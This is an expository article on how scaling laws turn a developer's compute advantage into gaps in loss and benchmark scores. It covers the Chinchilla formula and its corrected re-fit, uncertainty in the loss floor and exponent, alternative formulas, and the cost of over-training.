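# From compute ratios to loss gaps and benchmark gaps: how the mapping works and where it fails

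## Compute, loss and benchmark scores

Export controls on AI chips depend on how much worse a model will be if its developer has a third or a tenth of another's computing power for training. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that these controls are based on the premise that a rival with less compute will have durably weaker models. Scaling laws quantify the difference. These formulas, fitted to the results of past training runs, relate the resources a developer puts into a model to how well the model predicts text. A second fitted curve then relates this predictive accuracy to test scores.

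### Training compute

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Most language models are transformers, networks whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. They learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a good estimate is

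C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from simple counting. As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice that, another 4N. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives the same estimate for the standard case, in which the model reads its training text once. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, but these hardly matter for a ratio between two similar models.

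Take two developers who build models in the same way. The weaker one trains with 10^25 FLOP and the stronger one with either three or ten times as much. Each must decide how to split its compute between a bigger model and more text, and the split that gives the best prediction is the compute-optimal one. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, though Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, treat that figure as specific to one regime. Under the rule, the three budgets would pay for roughly these models:

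| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 3×10^25 FLOP | 500 billion | 10 trillion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion | 18 trillion |

So ten times the compute buys a model only about three times as large, with about three times as much text to learn from.

### Loss, and when two losses are comparable

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The penalty for the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" after the first three words. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and every further tenfold drop adds 2.30. The average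 penalty over a text is the cross-entropy, or simply the loss. Researchers measure it on held-out text, which the model did not see in training.

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and dividing it by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts it to bits. Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. A loss of 1.90 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 6.7, which is what a model would get if it always spread its probability evenly over 6.7 tokens.

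In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing models from different developers. Repetitive computer code is easier to predict than poetry, so a worse model can have the lower loss if its developer tested it on easier text. A single company can easily avoid this problem by testing all its models on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with 13 of its own models, using a held-out dataset from its own codebase. To compare their models, two companies would have to agree on a text that neither had trained on.

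Loss per token can mislead when models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 4,000-byte passage into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 800. If a model using the first has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and a model using the second has 2.5, the second model looks worse, but both have a total loss of 2,000 nats on the passage and predict it equally well. Tokenization can also make a model look better than it is. A tokenizer that was not trained on a script breaks it into many tiny pieces, and *Apples to Apples* (2026) explains how the larger token count lowers perplexity even though the model has not learned the language.

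The usual correction is to spread the loss over bytes instead of tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ 0.693)

Both models in the example score 0.72 bits per byte. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows that this measure is not quite neutral between tokenizers, although many papers treat it as neutral. Even untrained models get different scores under different tokenizers. A small difference in bits per byte between two companies' models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them. The same problem can affect comparisons within one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for a change of tokenizer at GPT-4o. The two developers in the example share a tokenizer and a test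 text, so they can be compared in nats per token.

### The power law and its floor

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Their compute law had an exponent of about 0.050 and no lower limit above zero, so ten times the compute reduced the total loss by 11%.

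The form now in common use adds a limit:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

Here E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. There must be a floor because text is not fully predictable. Many different words could reasonably follow "I really like", and a perfect model could do no better than give each its true probability. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−γ), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and γ, the compute exponent, sets how fast it falls as compute grows under compute-optimal training.

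Now give the stronger developer r times the weaker one's compute. Its reducible loss is

A·(rC)^(−γ) = r^(−γ) × A·C^(−γ)

which is the weaker developer's reducible loss multiplied by r^(−γ). The starting level C has dropped out of the multiplier. A threefold advantage removes the same proportion of reducible loss at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25, provided that the same law holds at both. How large a proportion depends only on the exponent:

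| Compute exponent γ | Reducible loss left with 3× compute | Reducible loss left with 10× compute | Compute multiple that halves reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 89% | about 1,000,000 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 79% | about 1,000 |
| 0.15 | 85% | 71% | about 100 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 63% | 32 |

Fogelson and colleagues put the halving multiple at roughly 90 for the Chinchilla law, a widely used 2022 fit. That multiple corresponds to an exponent a little above 0.15.

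More compute lowers the loss only modestly in nats, as an example with illustrative round numbers shows. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.70, the exponent is 0.15, and the weaker developer's reducible loss is 0.20, for a total of 1.90. A developer with three times the compute has a total loss of 1.87, and one with ten times the compute has 1.84. The tenfold increase removes 29% of the reducible loss but only 3% of the total.

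The gap in nats also shrinks as both developers use more compute. If each multiplies its compute by a hundred and the ratio stays at ten, the gap falls from 0.058 nats to 0.029. Fogelson and colleagues prove that even if the compute ratio keeps growing exponentially, the loss gap peaks once and then shrinks towards zero, because both losses are approaching the same floor.

Whether that amounts to the weaker developer catching up depends on the scale. While the compute ratio is constant, the difference between the logarithms of the two reducible losses stays at γ·ln r, so on a log scale the stronger developer keeps a constant lead. Fogelson and colleagues argue that this can be the more useful scale, since someone who needs a more reliable system may value each tenfold cut in its failure rate as much as the last.

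*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls the formula a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Researchers usually fit it to small runs and extrapolate to large ones, and Zhao and Ren note that uncertainty about the exponent γ matters more the further they extrapolate. An error of 0.01 in γ shifts the predicted reducible loss by about 7% after a thousandfold extrapolation. Researchers also cannot observe the loss floor directly, and an error in estimating it skews their estimates of A and γ.

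### From loss to a test score

Most people care about a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, more than its loss in nats. Benchmark scores have limits at both ends. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, has four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above guessing, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%.

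An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, fits this pattern. The standard one is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which climbs from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. Stretched to run between a guessing floor f and a ceiling c, it gives

score = f + (c − f) × σ(k·(L₀ − L))

where L is the model's loss, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets the steepness. (The floor f is a test score and has nothing to do with the loss floor E.) The same equation is simpler in log-odds form:

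ln[(score − f) ÷ (c − score)] = k·(L₀ − L)

The logarithm of (score − chance) / (maximum − score) changes linearly with loss, where chance is the score expected from guessing.

All-or-nothing scoring is a reason to expect some kind of S-shaped curve. Suppose a question takes twenty steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. At 90% reliability per step it answers 12% of such questions, and at 95% it answers 36%. Zhao and Ren use this kind of scoring to explain how steady underlying improvement can look like a sudden jump in the score. Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tokens and get a curve that is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute. Their curve is slightly lopsided, unlike the logistic curve, and their derivation treats tokens as independent, which they are not. The logistic curve is best regarded as a convenient shape that often fits.

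Put together, the calculation has two steps:

1. Compute to loss. Fit the power law to a set of training runs, and read off the loss at each developer's compute.
2. Loss to score. Fit the sigmoid to models whose loss and benchmark score are both known, and convert each developer's loss into a score.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this the traditional approach. Many versions use a task loss, which measures how well the model predicts the benchmark's correct answers rather than text in general. Loss is useful here because small models may all score at the level of guessing, which leaves no trend in the scores to extrapolate, while their loss is already falling smoothly.

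For a *gap* between two developers the two steps collapse into one line. The stronger developer's lead in log-odds is

k × (weaker developer's reducible loss) × (1 − r^(−γ))

The formula contains neither E nor L₀, although one still needs E to know how much of the weaker developer's loss is reducible. With the earlier round numbers, a steepness of 10 per nat and MMLU's limits, if the weaker model scores 59%, a rival with three times the compute would score about 64%, and one with ten times the compute about 69%. If the weaker model scored 90%, the rival with ten times the compute would be only about one point ahead.

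*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions in the method's second step: that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task, and that a logistic curve describes the relation. *Item Response Scaling Laws* notes that the sigmoid fit is sensitive to the initial values used in fitting. Errors in the first step also carry into the second, where the slope of the curve magnifies them. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), the target model, at 10^23 FLOP, was close to the steepest part of the curve, so small errors in predicted bits per byte became large errors in predicted accuracy.

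One can also fit scores directly to compute, without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared the two methods and found that direct fits consistently predicted scores better, which is a good reason to prefer them for forecasting. The two-step method is still useful for explaining a gap, because it separates how compute affects loss from how loss affects scores, and each step can be checked alone.

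### What the two developers have in common

The example isolates the effect of compute by giving both developers the same algorithms, data quality and post-training, but real rivals differ in all three.

Fogelson and colleagues use *effective* compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better methods and data. A developer with 10^25 FLOP and methods three times as efficient would therefore match a rival with 3×10^25 FLOP. Some improvements raise the exponent instead of acting as a fixed multiplier, and these give a larger benefit to developers with more compute.

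"The same data" means text of the same kind and quality, not the same amount. The stronger developer trains on more of it, which assumes that more is available.

Post-training is everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Pretraining loss does not measure its effect. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but also calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* rates reasoning models with public parameters on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of ability that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Among models with the same underlying perplexity,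 ability still rose over time at about 52% of the pace of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, about half of recent progress came from sources that the compute-to-loss step leaves out, and a developer with a tenth of the compute could use those sources to make up some of its deficit.

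## The Chinchilla law: what three or ten times the compute is worth in loss

To put numbers on the running example, we need measured values for the floor, the amplitude and the compute exponent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) supplied the values that most later calculations use, although it addressed a different problem, how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. The formula is named after Chinchilla, the model the team built to test their answer.

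### The runs and the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of this advice to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high. A short run with its own schedule would have reached a lower loss, so short training looked less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this by matching the schedule to the length of each run.

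"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways. The first was to find the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. The second was to train models of many sizes at each of nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP, then fit a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss at each budget. The first two methods had the best model size growing roughly as the square root of compute, with exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. The running example already uses this even split.

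The third method matters most here. It fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The researchers chose the five constants to minimise the Huber loss between the logarithms of predicted and observed losses, which penalises large misses less than squared error does, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. The values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They apply to loss in nats per token on DeepMind's own text collection, and another developer's data or tokenizer would change them.

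DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The analysis implied that Gopher was far too large for its budget, so the team used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every subset of the Pile, a public collection of varied text, and scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. This confirmed the advice about how to split compute between parameters and tokens, but it was a weaker test of the formula's constants, since these were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

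### From two exponents to one

The formula has separate exponents for parameters and tokens, but we need a single exponent for compute in the running example. We can derive it by assuming that the developer always chooses the best split of compute between parameters and tokens.

1. Training compute is C = 6ND, so a model with N parameters can afford D = C/(6N) tokens. With C fixed, the reducible loss depends only on N:

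   R = A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

2. Raising N shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative with respect to ln N to zero gives the condition for the best split:

   α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more tokens. Zhao and Ren show that R is strictly convex in ln N, so there is only one such point and it is the minimum.

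3. Substituting D = C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

   N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

   where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

4. Put these back into the formula. N^(−α) falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), and D^(−β) falls at the same rate, so the two terms combine:

   L = E + (A·G^(−α) + B·G^β)·(C/6)^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

This is the compute law of the previous section, with its amplitude and exponent now expressed through the fitted constants.

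The exponent γ is easier to interpret through its reciprocal, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to halve both terms. That takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters and 2^(1/β) times the tokens, and compute grows by the product of the two factors. With the published exponents, this means 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the tokens, or about 91 times the compute. If α and β are equal, γ is half of either.

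### The re-fit

The third method gave a slightly different split from the other two, with model size growing as compute to the power 0.46. The difference grows with scale. At Chinchilla's compute, the fitted formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to discover why. The original team had not released a table of losses, so the researchers, from Epoch AI, recovered the data from a figure. Each run appeared in it as a coloured dot, and the file stored every dot's position and colour. The positions gave model size and compute. For the losses they matched each colour to the figure's colour scale, which has 256 shades and so limits precision to about 0.01. They obtained 245 runs and set aside five with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. Fitting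 the same formula to the other 240 gave

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The published formula fit these runs poorly because of two mistakes. One was rounding. The original article prints β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. Because D is so large, this small change inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Rounding accounted for most of the poor fit, but the unrounded formula still fit clearly worse than the new one.

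The other mistake was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over their runs when they should have summed it. Averaging doesn't change which constants fit best, but it makes the error, and every improvement in it, hundreds of times smaller. As a result, the optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants, stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the original team's lead members confirmed this.

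Early stopping also explains why the original results included an implausibly narrow interval. The reported interval for the exponent of model size, β/(α+β), ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Such intervals are usually computed with the bootstrap, which refits the formula to many random resamples of the runs and records how much the constants vary. If the optimiser stops almost at once, the constants hardly move from their starting values, so the results look far more certain than they are. The proper standard error was 0.018, which makes the interval roughly fifty times wider.

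Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, also found a wide interval, without the noise that reading losses from colours could have added. They decoded 115 runs from a figure that plots loss as a position on an axis, which the file records much more precisely than a shade. Their interval was about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the width of the reported one, around a central estimate of 0.50. They could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting each resample's fit from the finished fit. Their result covers how to split compute and does not give a new estimate of the loss floor.

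With the corrected constants, the third method agrees with the other two and gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the well-known advice still holds. But the many people who copied the original formula to predict losses were using the wrong constants.

### Working the example

Under the corrected formula, the weaker developer's best split of 10^25 FLOP is 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens. The parameter term is 0.048 nats and the data term is 0.046, for a reducible loss of 0.095. The compute exponent is 0.3478 × 0.3658 ÷ 0.7136 = 0.178. Three times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 3^(−0.178) = 0.82, which removes 0.017 nats. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.66, which removes 0.032 nats.

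The same steps for the original formula, with β as printed and as the source file has it, give:

| | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Parameter exponent α | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent γ | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Best tokens per parameter at 10^25 FLOP | 122 | 76 | 17 |
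| Reducible loss at 10^25 FLOP (nats) | 0.155 | 0.145 | 0.095 |
| Gap with 3× compute (nats) | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Gap with 10× compute (nats) | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Compute multiple that halves reducible loss | 91 | 88 | 49 |

Under the re-fit, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, compared with 30% under the printed formula, but there is only about 60% as much reducible loss to remove, so the gap in nats is smaller. Almost all of the change comes from the data exponent. Halving the parameter term takes a little over seven times the parameters under either formula, while halving the data term takes 11.9 times the tokens under the printed formula and 6.7 times under the re-fit.

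The compute multiple needed to halve reducible loss matters for policy arguments. Fogelson and colleagues used a multiple of roughly 90 for the Chinchilla law, which follows from the original constants. The corrected constants give about 50, so a developer who is behind can halve its reducible loss with much less extra compute than the earlier figure implied.

A loss gap of 0.03 nats is about 3% in perplexity, but it can accompany a gap of several points on a benchmark. With the corrected constants, the formula puts Gopher's loss 0.026 nats above Chinchilla's, close to the 0.028 nats that separate two models at that scale when one has three times the compute. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU. It also had a better optimiser, so the way it split compute between parameters and training data may not explain the whole difference.

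Besiroglu and colleagues give standard errors of about 0.02 for both α and β. If the two errors were independent, the corrected exponent γ would have a standard error of about 0.007 and a 95% range of about 0.164 to 0.192, which would put the halving multiple between 37 and 68. The errors are probably not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The floor is a bigger worry, because its standard error of 0.03 nats is about a third of the whole reducible loss at 10^25 FLOP. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, the floor rose from 1.82 to 1.89, and the standard error of B became about five times B itself. Five of the 245 runs change the fit this much because the data constrain the floor only weakly.

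### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

In a training run, we can measure only the sum of the floor and the reducible loss, so we have to estimate each part from the shape of the fitted curve.

Suppose the runs cluster around some level of compute, where the reducible loss is R. They determine the curve's height there, E + R, quite precisely. They also determine its slope against ln C, which is −γR for the law L = E + A·C^(−γ). But these are only two constraints on three unknowns, E, A and γ. If the floor E is a tenth of a nat higher, R must be lower by the same amount to keep the height right. The exponent γ must then be higher to keep the slope right, and the amplitude A adjusts to match. Only the curvature, γ²R, distinguishes the two fits, and measuring it requires precise losses over a wide range of compute.

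At 10^20 FLOP, the original and corrected formulas both predict a loss of 2.553 nats, and their slopes are almost identical, at 0.133 and 0.131. But the reducible part of the loss is 0.86 nats under the original formula and 0.74 under the corrected one.

The same thing happens with other datasets. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares two designs for models that handle both images and text, with six points per design over a roughly tenfold range of compute. Fixing the floor at lower values and refitting lowered every exponent. But on mixed image and text data, the design without a separate image encoder had the higher exponent whatever the floor. So it can be safe to conclude that one recipe scales better than another even when neither exponent is well known.

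Leaving out the floor is the extreme case. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits loss against model size for six models from the public Pythia series, with and without a floor. The two exponents differ by nearly a factor of two, and the fit without a floor has almost ten times the squared error. Many published plots show loss as a straight line on logarithmic axes, but if there is a floor, the line should bend. Subtracting an estimated floor straightens the line only if the estimate is extremely accurate. Accuracy matters most at the high-compute end, where little reducible loss remains.

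### How the error grows with distance

The runs behind the Chinchilla law reach about 1.3×10^22 FLOP. The weaker developer in the running example trains with nearly 800 times as much. Two formulas that agree within the data can drift apart over such a distance:

| Weaker developer's compute (FLOP) | Loss, original (unrounded) | Loss, re-fit | Gap with 10× compute, original | Gap with 10× compute, re-fit |
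|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.553 | 2.553 | 0.258 | 0.248 |
| 10^21 | 2.295 | 2.306 | 0.181 | 0.164 |
| 10^22 | 2.115 | 2.141 | 0.126 | 0.109 |
| 10^25 | 1.838 | 1.912 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 10^26 | 1.795 | 1.880 | 0.030 | 0.021 |

At 10^25 FLOP the two formulas' predicted losses differ by 0.074 nats, more than twice the reduction in loss that the re-fit predicts from ten times the compute. This is a serious difference for someone forecasting the loss of a single model. It matters much less when comparing two developers, because the floor cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, and the formulas' predictions of the gap differ by only 0.012 nats. In relative terms, though, the difference in the predicted gap has grown from 4% at 10^20 FLOP to 36% at 10^25.

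All of this assumes that the law keeps its form up to 10^25 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues already had a reason to doubt this. When they fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range, the lines gave different extrapolations, which suggests that the underlying trend is curved. They did not include this curvature in the law.

### Which runs to fit

Some of the uncertainty depends on which models a researcher chooses to train. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied a common shortcut. Since about 20 tokens per parameter is near the best ratio, many teams train a series of models at that ratio alone and fit the law to them. Every run then has D = kN for the same k, and the formula becomes

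L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

If α and β are close, the last two terms have nearly the same shape. The runs then determine the sum of the terms, but not how much of it comes from parameters and how much from data. Many pairs of A and B fit equally well but give very different predictions for models with a different ratio of data to parameters. The problem grows as the inverse square of the difference between α and β, and that difference is only 0.018 in the corrected formula.

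Kricheli and colleagues compared two kinds of design by training about 1,900 small models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, and fitting four types of law to the results from each. One design used twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other used a grid in which model size and data varied separately. On models left out of both fits, the laws fitted to the grid predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.156 nats, against 0.237 for the fixed ratios. The researchers also derived a test for checking a design before training, which 11 of 24 published designs passed. Hoffmann and colleagues' design passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, so poor coverage does not explain the problems with their constants.

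The advantage has not yet been seen in larger models. On five public collections of fully trained runs, grid-like subsets did better in only 47% of comparisons at the same threshold. The case for wide coverage at the scale of the running example is therefore mostly mathematical.

A series of models trained at one ratio of tokens to parameters determines the combined curve along that ratio. That is enough for the comparison in the example, because both developers train at the best ratio, which barely changes between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The shortcut fails when one of them departs from that ratio, for instance by over-training a small model to make it cheaper to run.

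### A different formula

The Chinchilla formula adds the parameter and data terms, which implies that extra data is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta and found that it was wrong on their data. Increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They proposed a formula with one more constant:

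L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the two main sets of runs examined, k was between 0.31 and 0.45.

One of their tests is close to the problem of the running example. They took 14 series of models, each with its own ratio of tokens to parameters, hid the eight most expensive runs in each series and predicted them from the cheaper ones. The average errors were:

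| Law | Near the best ratio (10–40 tokens per parameter) | All ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Skaling | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Separate power law for each ratio | 0.8% | 1.0% |

At a loss of 1.9 nats, a 3.5% error is 0.066 nats, more than the gap from tenfold compute in the running example. A 0.8% error is 0.015 nats, most of the gap from threefold compute under the re-fit. Predictions for two developers from the same law will share much of their error, so the predicted gap should be more accurate than either predicted loss. But these runs went no higher than about 4×10^21 FLOP, and the table above shows how extrapolating further affects the error.

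Near the best ratio, the simplest method did best. It fits a separate power law in compute to models that all have the same ratio, and it slightly beat the more general formula. This is consistent with the analysis by Kricheli and colleagues, in which such a series of models can determine only the combined curve. A developer who wants to know how much three times the compute would lower the loss, with everything else unchanged, can reasonably fit that curve and skip the five-constant formula.

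The choice of formula can change the gap by more than the re-fit did. The outer power k multiplies the compute exponent, which becomes kαβ/(α+β), and a smaller exponent goes with a lower floor. On the runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves, the Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.75 nats and an exponent of 0.16, while Skaling has a floor of 1.14 and an exponent of 0.10. Halving the reducible loss would take about 70 times the compute under the Chinchilla formula and roughly 750 times under Skaling. But Skaling's lower floor also leaves much more loss to remove, so when both formulas are extrapolated to 10^25 FLOP with the rounded constants, the tenfold gap is about 0.10 nats under Skaling and 0.04 under the Chinchilla formula. Skaling predicts a loss of about 1.60 at that point, which is below the Chinchilla formula's floor.

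Skaling deserves more trust on these data because its predictions for three held-out runs at about 10^22 FLOP were off by 0.7% on average, against 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula. However, Videau and colleagues do not take its low floor literally, because none of their runs came near the point where loss stops falling. The data therefore determine the total loss but not how it divides between the floor and the reducible part. On the original Chinchilla runs, the two formulas were about equally accurate, with k at 0.77 and floors of 1.91 and 1.85, so the extra constant is not a strong reason to abandon the re-fit's gaps of 0.017 and 0.032 nats. A gap of 0.10 nats still can't be ruled out for a developer with a different training recipe.

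Videau and colleagues suspect that datasets differ in k partly because teams tune training settings, such as the learning rate, differently. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning mattered more than anything else in fitting a law. The paper fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, trying different numbers of random combinations of settings at each size. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations. One appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tunes too little will therefore record losses that are too high for its small models and about right for its large ones. The fitted curve then falls too steeply, which makes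 extra compute look more valuable than it is.

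## Over-trained and data-limited models: equal compute, unequal loss

The gaps of 0.017 and 0.032 nats in the running example assume that both developers split their compute optimally, that neither runs out of new text, and that both train on the same kind of text. Developers often depart from all three assumptions, so two models with the same training compute can have quite different losses, and the model with more compute can even have the higher loss.

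### The cost of over-training

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, so a developer with many users saves money by keeping N small. Training the smaller model on far more tokens than is compute-optimal partly makes up for its size. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, measured how this over-training affects loss. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They tuned their training settings only at a ratio of 20, which they considered close to optimal.

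At each ratio, the reducible loss plotted against compute on logarithmic axes formed a straight line, and the lines for different ratios were nearly parallel. The slope of such a line is the compute exponent and its height is the amplitude. Over-training therefore raised the amplitude and left the exponent roughly unchanged. Gadre and colleagues expressed this as

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^γ + b·M^(−γ))·C^(−γ)

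where M is the number of tokens per parameter. This is the Chinchilla formula in other variables. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, the number of parameters is √(C/6M) and the number of tokens is √(CM/6). If α and β are equal, both terms of the Chinchilla formula then fall as the same power of compute, γ = α/2. In the brackets, the first term is the cost of a small model, which grows with M, and the second is the cost of too little data, which shrinks. An appendix to the 2024 version of *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* shows that unequal exponents give the same result, as long as the developer keeps M at a fixed multiple of its optimal value.

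Gadre and colleagues fitted the law to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320, which together used 2.4×10^19 FLOP. They then predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter, which took over 300 times as much compute. The prediction was off by 0.7%, as was another for a model with 6.9 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. That is accurate enough for planning a training run, but at a loss of 1.9 nats the error is about 0.013 nats, which is again most of the gap that threefold compute produces.

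The law was less accurate in other conditions. Losses at 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend, and the fitted constants put the best ratio in that range, between 3 and 7, so the law locates the optimum poorly. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did 15.4% better than predicted on text from its own training dataset. Gadre and colleagues suspect that its 900 billion training tokens included near-duplicates of the test text. The law's errors were also often large when models trained on filtered English web text were tested on computer code.

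A better formula may help with such extrapolations. Videau and colleagues added their outer exponent to the Chinchilla formula and more than halved its error in extrapolating to larger amounts of data on Farseer, a public grid of about 1,000 runs.

### Comparing developers with different habits

The law gives a simple price for over-training. At the best ratio the two terms in the brackets are equal. Training at m times that ratio multiplies one by m^γ and the other by m^(−γ), so the reducible loss rises by a factor of

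(m^γ + m^(−γ)) ÷ 2

Raising this factor to the power 1/γ converts it into compute. The result is how many times less compute an optimally trained model would need for the same loss. With the re-fitted compute exponent of 0.178, the price is:

| Tokens per parameter, relative to the optimum | Increase in reducible loss | Equivalent reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3% | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 9% | 1.6 times |
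| 32 times | 20% | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 36% | 5.5 times |

Moderate over-training raises loss only slightly for a given amount of compute. Gadre and colleagues also found that runs at 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter all came close to the lowest losses for their compute.

If both developers in the running example over-train to the same degree, the higher amplitude applies to both. Three times the compute still removes 18% of the reducible loss, and ten times removes 34%. But the reducible loss is larger, so the gaps in nats grow. At 100 times the optimal ratio, they would be 0.023 and 0.043 nats, up from 0.017 and 0.032.

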